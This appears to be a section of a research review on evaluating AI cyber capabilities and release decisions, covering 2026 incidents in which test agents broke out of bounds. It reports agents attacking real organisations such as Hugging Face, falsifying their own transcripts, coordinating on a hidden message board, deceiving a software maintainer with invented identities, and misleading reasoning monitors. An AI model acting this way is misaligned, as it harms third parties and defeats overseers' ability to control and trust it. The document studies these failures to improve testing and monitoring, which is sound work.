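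Sandbox tests without defenders probably overstate the chance that one autonomous attack succeeds against a particular well-defended company, which is the estimate a bank mostly needs when deciding how to protect itself. They may also understate the total harm from a model that many people can use against many targets, because attackers can choose targets with weaker defences. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate of that total harm.

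Researchers can't estimate either well from the existing evidence. They could improve the first estimate by running the same model many times on one network, with and without a human security team, and ending a run when the team shuts the agent out. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Researchers could then vary the agent's starting point and budget separately. If success stayed rare even with large budgets and repeated attempts, that would support the view that results from undefended ranges overstate the danger.

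It would also help to test several models in a range and then, with permission, on real systems. If the models ranked in the same order both times, with similar gaps between their scores, developers could use the cheaper range test with more confidence. Some of this work has begun. AISI had models search a test copy of its own research platform for two weeks, and the models found several real problems, which staff then fixed. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* benchmark uses real devices, databases and networks with their usual defences, and models get no hint about where to look.

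The second estimate requires data on real attacks, including failed ones. Developers could publish how many organisations a banned account targeted and how many it got into, as Anthropic roughly did in 2025. Security firms could report the same for attacks they can recognise as using open-weight models. If the number of victims rose after each new model became available while success rates in defended ranges stayed low, the ranges would probably be missing something that real attackers can use, such as weaker targets or employees they can deceive.

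## Do models stay within bounds during realistic cyber tests?

Several leading models went out of bounds in 2026. While trying to finish security exercises, agents running OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into the systems of real organisations, and one tried to trick a real programmer into accepting malicious code. Nobody had told them to attack these targets. Evaluators call these unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside the task and targets that the operators intended. Tests that provoke such actions can themselves cause harm.

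### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents should have had no internet access and no contact with each other. OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, so that they could install software.

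Artifactory had its own internet access so it could fetch packages, and the agents found a way to send other requests through it. Because the agents shared the service, they could also leave messages there for each other. They had started doing so during training in May, and an OpenAI team saw some of this activity late that month. But the leaders who dealt with an Artifactory outage in early July didn't know about the messages. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board.

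Over the next few days the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging system. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, and that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. The agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Staff began stopping the runs after an alert on 19 July. The next day they connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face, which had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

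Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already worked out the flag they needed from the benchmark's public code, but they had read that the grader also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face couldn't have raised their scores.

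Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. If the researchers are right, hiding the benchmark's answers better wouldn't have removed the main motive for the attack.

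Some agents also tried to falsify their own records because they expected the grader to read them. In roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command. These changes were small, but evaluators rely on transcripts to learn what an agent did, so they may also need logs that the agent can't alter.

Some agents read the message board and refused to take part. One agent stopped because the attack seemed unauthorised, then resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A test with a single agent would miss this influence between agents.

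The investigation was mostly limited to 7 to 13 July, and its data lacked a small part of the agents' communication. The researchers also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The counts are therefore approximate, though OpenAI's account agrees on the main events.

There is little reason to expect the same behaviour from ChatGPT, because OpenAI had switched off many protections for the test. OpenAI later built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The incident is much better evidence about the risks inside a developer's own research systems than about ChatGPT.

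### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. It reported three incidents on 30 July and found a fourth in August. All four happened in CTF tasks built by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models didn't have to break out of their environments, and each worked alone.

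| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Made its target unreachable by mistake and couldn't end the task | Entered a third party's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name | Downloaded user records and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account |
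| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into a neighbouring system, downloaded files and installed a remote-control program |
| Mythos 5 | Decided to reach its target through a public software registry | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |

Mythos 5 had to register with an email address to publish its package, and it needed a phone number to get the email address. It tried to find money to pay for a number, and when that failed, it found an email provider that didn't require one. The registry removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that the 15 systems all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware, which probably limited the damage.

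The Opus 4.6 case shows why agents need a way to stop. The model recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. The model tried seven more times during the run. It still chose to attack an outside system, but a working command might well have ended the run before the attack.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models. It had deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents had no instruction to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed one.

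In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

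The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Two of the actions came from one GPT-5.6 Sol run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the other nine runs were from Mythos 5.

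| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to such actions and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten affected runs only about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them.

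If one agent starts a campaign like this and eight later agents continue it, evaluators would count nine affected runs out of 43, although only one agent started it on its own. AISI's 21% may therefore be much higher than the rate at which a fresh agent would begin such an attack. The comparison between models is also less certain, since one unusual run may have led to several others. The later runs are still worrying because they show that an agent may adopt another agent's unsanctioned plan if it finds one.

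AISI also found that errors in some prompts led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits, which may have encouraged it to look outside them. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites an August Reuters story, based on reporting by The Information, that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

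### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, which is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. This was a reasonable first reading, because the company had told the models that they had no internet access, and cyber ranges often contain realistic companies and websites. The models also repeatedly described the environment as a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack when it recognised a real company.

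By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault, in two ways. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other was recklessness, or pursuing their task even when this could cause harm. The company said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude had written. It regarded the incidents as more serious cases of faults it had seen before rather than a new kind of misalignment.

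Mythos 5's reasoning shows the bias. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic's September assessment found no attempt to hide evidence in the four incidents. In the AISI case, however, the agent had disguised its earlier activity. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic's October study of that case found severe overreach and dishonesty.

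The two explanations are compatible. None of the four incidents would have happened if Irregular's environments had been properly closed, but the open connection doesn't explain why one model eventually stopped while another kept going for hundreds of actions. Outside checks are valuable because Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, and AISI has said it intends to work with METR on a review of its own.

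### Rerunning the incidents with changes

Anthropic tested the models' stated beliefs with resampling experiments. Researchers stop a transcript at a chosen action, change something in it, and have the model continue from there many times. If the model then acts differently, the change probably affected its decision. The method doesn't rely on the model's explanation, which may be wrong or dishonest.

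In one experiment, researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing its package. When they added signs of a real system, such as genuine security certificates, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, roughly as often as without the added signs.

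When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 always abandoned that route. In 22% of reruns, it then looked for a simulated place to upload the package. The model could therefore respond to a target being real, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also checked whether the model could recognise evidence that a system was real. It showed each result from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had described results as part of a simulation after 72% of its actions and clearly called them real after only 1%. The comparison is imperfect because the copies were asked the question directly, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The model seems to have been able to recognise a real system but to have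 stopped doing so once it had a plan.

Reminders about scope worked best when they were recent. A message saying that only the named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model took three more turns after reading it. This suggests that one instruction at the start may not be enough for a run of nearly 2,000 actions, though it might still work by preventing the plan from forming.

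Reruns make the internal research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. Anthropic restarted the transcript from the point where the model had recognised a real company, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If each further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, half of the runs would stop within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely related, some runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely. But when the instructions let the model end a broken task without a penalty, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

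Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The table shows how often the model kept interacting with the company's systems after different changes to the transcript.

| What the researchers added | Opus 4.7 continued |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
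| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

In most of the remaining 23%, the model only read pages or data. More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but information about permission made a large difference. Mythos 5 was wrong about what was real, while Opus 4.7 was wrong about what it was allowed to attack, so evaluators can't expect one kind of warning to work on every model.

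These experiments may overstate how readily the models attack, because each rerun began with a transcript full of the model's earlier bad decisions. Anthropic also used AI graders, and could check only some of their judgements by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

AISI reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of AISI's evaluation and found that the model often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

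### Testing conduct without real targets

Evaluators can study this behaviour safely by having a second AI model, the auditor, simulate the outside world. When the model under test issues a command, the auditor writes a plausible result, so no command reaches a real computer. Every run can also start fresh, so no agent finds accounts left by an earlier one.

Anthropic used this method to build a CTF task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. A second set of tasks involved ordinary programming work, and the model had to probe or break the boundary of its sandbox to succeed.

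| Model | Severely harmful action in the CTF task | Tried to leave its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst model at staying within bounds in the CTF task, which supports the view that its record in AISI's tests wasn't just the result of connected runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In the sandbox tasks, the newest models had the lowest rates of going out of bounds. Newer Claude models therefore stay within bounds better than older ones in some tests but not in others.

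The percentages don't predict how often a model would do this in ordinary use, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear permissions. The company also warns against using the results to rank the models precisely.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding a model for cheating in training can make it more likely to attack outsiders later.

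Training can also reduce the problem. Anthropic made some training tasks impossible and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and one without them. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose that one, but it now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

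In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training, using a wider range of such tasks. Graders scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. The tasks rewarded the model for what it did, so the model is less likely to have only learned to write more acceptable reasons. But the score measures reasoning in simulations, so a lower score doesn't guarantee that the model would attack real systems less often.

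Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested the model in a fully simulated setting with the cyber classifiers off. AISI found that Astra attacked targets outside its task at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Astra's actions again included creating fake identities.

By contrast, OpenAI reports that in its own tests Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, which fits Astra's clean record on planted targets. Both findings can be true, because the tests used different situations. A model may learn to ignore tempting targets near its own test equipment and still be willing to deceive an outside programmer. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

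### When a model thinks the target is fake

Simulated tests have a weakness, because a model that says its target is fake and then attacks it is right about the target and harms nobody. In Anthropic's CTF task, whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it thought the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 believed the whole environment was simulated in about three quarters of its runs with such actions. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

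A model's belief that it is being tested gives some reason to discount the results. A person who shoots opponents in a video game isn't showing a willingness to shoot real people. The model may also have good grounds for this belief if the auditor model gives itself away, for example by writing messages that don't sound human.

However, Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when it was on the real internet. If a model makes this claim whether or not it is true, the claim can't excuse the model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's output includes a claim to know that it is in one. Their advice seems right for models that reach this conclusion on weak grounds. Results from a simulation with obvious mistakes are harder to interpret, and evaluators should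 first check how convincing the simulation was.

Good behaviour in a simulation is also ambiguous, because a model might hold back either because it respects the limits or because it suspects that someone is watching. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of the test.

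It would help to separate two quantities. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had said that the environment was a simulation. For these models, the chance of a harmful run is therefore

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{says simulated}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{says simulated})$$

If a model called the environment simulated in 60% of runs and caused harm in 55% of those, it would do both in 33% of all runs. A more convincing simulation might lower the first percentage without making the model more careful. The second is a better measure of how the model behaves once it has decided that its actions don't matter. Anthropic found that both rates were lower for the newer models than for Mythos 5, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from better recognition of what is real.

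Training may encourage models to assume that they are in a simulation, because most of the websites and companies they encounter there are imitations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest in an imitation system and justified it on the grounds that the system wasn't real. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of the tasks involved, though it hasn't found a single root cause of Mythos 5's behaviour.

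### Realism and containment

Evaluators want a test to resemble a real attack, but an agent in a realistic test may be able to reach real victims. Cutting off internet access protects outsiders. It also lowers some scores and gives the model a clue that it is being tested, which makes its behavior harder to interpret.

A sandbox can also fail to conceal the test from the model. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, along with one of its human operators.

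Evaluators can avoid some of the conflict by testing hacking ability and conduct separately. They can measure ability in a closed range with the necessary tools already installed, and study conduct in a simulation that appears to give the model access to the whole internet. These tests aren't fully realistic, but they don't need a live connection to strangers' computers.

It takes almost no effort to state in a prompt which systems a model may attack, and Anthropic thinks that its models might never have gone onto the internet if the prompts had done so. But a test with such a statement mainly measures whether a model follows an explicit rule. Customers may forget to include one, so evaluators also need to test what the model does without it, which they can do safely in a simulation.

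AISI requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer network controls to its ranges and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Anthropic has tightened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution, a situation it had never tested before the incidents.

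Both organisations are also adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress. Ordinary misuse classifiers are poorly suited to this because they react to any kind of hacking. Those on Fable 5 would have flagged more than 40% of the actions in each of Anthropic's three main incidents, including many before the model had reached the internet. A monitor for cyber tests has to allow attacks on the permitted target and stop the agent when it goes beyond that target. Anthropic says its new monitors, which halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets online, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents.

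A model's justifications for its actions may mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning. An Anthropic monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was fake. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's transcript, however, the monitor relied on the model's admission of harm and would probably have missed the incident without it. Evaluators may therefore do best to run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it.

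OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it hadn't switched them on for the ExploitGym runs. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring. It now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

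Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, but that the model's behavior still matters because people increasingly give agents long, unsupervised tasks. A company that uses an agent to check its own network may have to give the agent real passwords and an internet connection, so the company can't rely on a sealed sandbox to stop it from attacking someone else.

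## How should the three kinds of evidence be weighed in a release decision?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to combine its training record, benchmark scores and sandbox results into one decision. One way to do this is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until the system goes out of service.

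A safety case covers only the use it describes. A case for the public version of GPT-6 Astra, with its classifiers on, wouldn't cover the version for approved defenders, which allows more cybersecurity work.

A developer can argue that a model is unable to do serious harm, or that it is able to but its protections will prevent that. Sandbox tests are the most important evidence for the first argument, while the second relies mainly on attacks against the model and its protections.

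### The inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument for cyber attacks in four steps:

1. Choose the easiest ways in which the model could help cause serious harm. In their example, someone with technical skills but no security training uses it to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. Choose tasks that stand in for this attack, such as one set of CTF tasks on finding flaws and another on exploiting them.
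3. Set a pass mark, such as the score of an apprentice in cybersecurity, preferably by testing real people.
4. Test the model, and show that the evaluators brought out its full ability.

If the model can't raise the untrained person to the apprentice's level, it probably can't help with harder attacks either. Each step rests on assumptions, and the template lists ways, called defeaters, that these could fail. For example, commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on, or a hostile government might have better data than the evaluators had for training the model further.

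The template treats each claim as true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could use probabilities. A case can be fairly weak even if each of its claims looks strong. For example, if a case needs five independent claims to hold and each is 95% likely, the chance that all five hold is $0.95^5$, or about 77%.

For the strongest models, the argument now fails at the fourth step. Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's single tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network in every attempt. These results can't be evidence of inability at any pass mark.

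Developers can still use the argument for much weaker models, or for narrower claims. Irregular recorded no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, which partly supports a claim about those targets. But a developer would need many more failed attempts, with better tools and larger budgets, before relying on that claim.

Some of the template's assumptions are also out of date. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called attacks by autonomous AI systems speculative and thought models were very unlikely to be capable of underperforming on purpose, but OpenAI has since found Astra holding back on some security work. Goemans and colleagues planned to handle new kinds of attack by watching for them after release and taking the model offline if necessary. This plan matters more now that models can do original security research, but it can't work for open-weight models.

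### How test results become ratings

Developers' safety policies set thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger protections. The table paraphrases some of the cyber thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum lists for its members. Developers revise these policies, so the wording may have changed.

| Developer and level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice |
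| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a goal |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
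| Meta, first of three | Take over a well-protected company network from start to finish |

Meta's threshold describes a task, so a range can test it almost directly. Google DeepMind's threshold requires an estimate of real-world harm, so evaluators have to add assumptions about who would use the model, against whom and how often. The same range result could therefore show that a model crosses Meta's threshold but leave it unclear whether the model crosses Google DeepMind's.

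The Forum's members broadly agree that no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers should consider several kinds of evidence together. They suggest checking whether the model is significantly better than existing tools at the hardest parts of an attack, such as finding a zero-day or writing complex malware. They haven't agreed on which combination of results is enough. Their policies also include little about how a model might help highly skilled attackers, who may be able to do the most damage.

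OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was at that level, partly because the model had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control. On 17 November it also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical.

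According to Constantin, AISI says its Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. Irregular's failed attacks on fully hardened targets are evidence against it, but the definition of Critical doesn't specify how hardened a target must be or how many systems count as "many". Given this uncertainty, OpenAI's rating seems reasonable, because rating a dangerous model too low could lead to weak protections, while rating it too high mostly costs time and money.

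OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical, but it can't use the inability argument to justify the release. Its policy also requires protections during the model's development. After the August finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

### The safeguards argument

A safeguards argument has to show that attackers can't get much use out of the model's abilities. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection for Astra, and also has to prevent theft of the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without most of these protections. For the same reason, a developer that publishes its weights can hardly use this argument.

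A model's refusals and a classifier may give less protection together than their separate test results suggest. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. If a classifier caught 90% of those, only 0.85% of all the requests would get through. But OpenAI chose the requests to be difficult, and a jailbreak that works on the model may also work on the classifier. If every one did, the full 8.5% would get through. Only a test of the complete system can show which figure is closer.

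Developers need to test a model with its safeguards on as well as off, because a test with them off doesn't show what a customer could get the model to do.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come close to such a pair, since Mythos 5 lacks Fable's strict safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because requests that its classifiers flag as cyber work go to that model instead. The gap between Fable and Mythos shows how much ability the classifiers withhold from ordinary users, and so how much an attacker could gain by getting past them.

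AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with safeguards off, so they provide only the first half of such a pair. For the second half, evaluators could give skilled attackers the public version of Astra and the same network, and let them try to get around Astra's safeguards.

OpenAI made this kind of comparison after the attack on Hugging Face. Based on retrospective tests, the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This is useful evidence, but OpenAI already knew which attack it was testing for.

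### What published safeguard tests have found

Anthropic used automated attackers to test Fable 5's cyber safeguards. SC Media reports that the attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks.

The company also offered the public rewards for jailbreaks. About 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks and no universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly any request). Yet ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that a jailbreak led to a 19-day suspension of the model, until 1 July.

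These results are compatible, because a jailbreak can be serious without being universal. But they show why a large number of failed attempts can be misleading. The 100,000 attempts took an estimated 1,000 hours, which ten people working full time could match in two and a half weeks. Attackers can also reuse a jailbreak, so the time needed to find the first one may matter more than the share of attempts that fail.

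A count of jailbreaks doesn't show how bad each one is. Anthropic has therefore drafted a five-level severity scale, and OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system. If developers adopt the same scale, their results will be easier to compare.

OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It also says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. This second figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how much harmful activity still gets through or how many of the blocked users were defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards also affect legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

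The tests of Astra's refusals are stronger in one respect, because half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. In another test, attackers could hold a conversation and change their approach, and Astra passed only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on both. However, OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers, so they measure only one layer of protection.

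Good results may not carry over to the next version. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the two new models less resistant to jailbreaks in some ways and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning. A developer therefore has to repeat its safeguard tests for each version, even if the update seems small.

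### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Main error | Cost | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The developer has tried to fix known weaknesses | Assuming that the model will resist new attacks | Computing time, and often more refusals of legitimate requests | Results against attackers left out of training, with false refusals |
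| Red-team benchmark | The model rarely complies with requests like those in the test | Treating a low score as resistance to skilled attackers | Low once the requests and judge exist | Private cyber requests, repeated attempts, a checked judge and a set of defenders' requests |
| Realistic sandbox test | The model can complete an attack, or failed to under stated conditions | Treating failure as inability, or success as proof of success against a defended company | Months to build a hard range, then often hundreds of dollars per run | A model known to succeed, better tools, active defenders and a review of every transcript |

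A report that a model underwent adversarial training deserves little weight without test results. A verified success in a sandbox should count heavily, because it can be enough to refute the argument that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. Benchmarks are most useful for finding common failures with little effort, so that a developer can fix them before running harder tests.

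Several reassuring results may also share one fault, such as a judge that misses harmful code or a model that can tell when it is being tested. Kaur points out that if a model uses one strategy whenever it detects a test, running more tests that it detects can reveal only a limited amount about how it behaves elsewhere. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

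### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model against a collection of known jailbreaks. The model then gives no harmful answers to 520 harmful cyber prompts. With its safeguards off, it fails all ten attempts to take over a simulated company network. The developer wants to release it to the public.

The developer can conclude from the prompts that the model probably gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.57% of similar requests. This assumes that the prompts are reasonably independent, the judge is reliable, and the prompts weren't used in training. The developer can also conclude from the range that the model's success rate on that network, with those tools and limits, is probably below 26%.

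The developer can't conclude that the model is unable to carry out an attack or that it will resist a skilled attacker. It also can't multiply 0.57% by 26% and claim that an attack has at most a 0.15% chance of success, because an attacker who finds one working jailbreak can reuse it, and the model's refusals then offer little protection.

The results also don't measure how useful the model is to defenders. Staff would have to read the ten range transcripts to learn anything about whether the model stays in scope. Even then, a model that goes out of scope in 3% of runs would stay in scope in all ten about 74% of the time.

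Before paying for anything else, the developer should check that the range works by running a model known to be able to solve it.

The most informative next test would probably be an attack on the complete system, with safeguards on, by a skilled team that had no part in training the model. The team should choose its own approach, adapt to what it sees and attempt harmful tasks with many steps. Its success rate against a deliberately weakened model should also be known.

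A calculation with invented starting odds shows why. Suppose the developer first thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, where unsafe means a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% and safe means a rate of 0.05%. The 520 clean prompts lower the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to about 44%. Suppose also that the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones.

| Next result | Probability that the model is unsafe |
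|---|---|
| Another 520 prompts without a harmful answer | 37% |
| The team fails | 8% |
| The team succeeds | 87% |

Either result from the team could reasonably change the decision, but another clean benchmark result would hardly affect it. Ten more failures on the range would lower the upper bound on the model's success rate there from 26% to about 14%, which still wouldn't show that the model can't succeed.

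The answer would be different if the developer planned to publish the weights, because the case for release would then have to depend on the model being unable to carry out attacks. The best next test would be to run the model on the same range with a better harness and a much larger budget, then on harder ranges if it still failed.

### Who checks the developer

Because developers have a commercial interest in the release decision, outsiders need to check which tests the developers chose and how they interpreted the results. Governments sometimes do this before release. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its launch, but did not publish the Zero Energy results until 1 December. For two weeks after the launch, the public had OpenAI's own rating but not these results.

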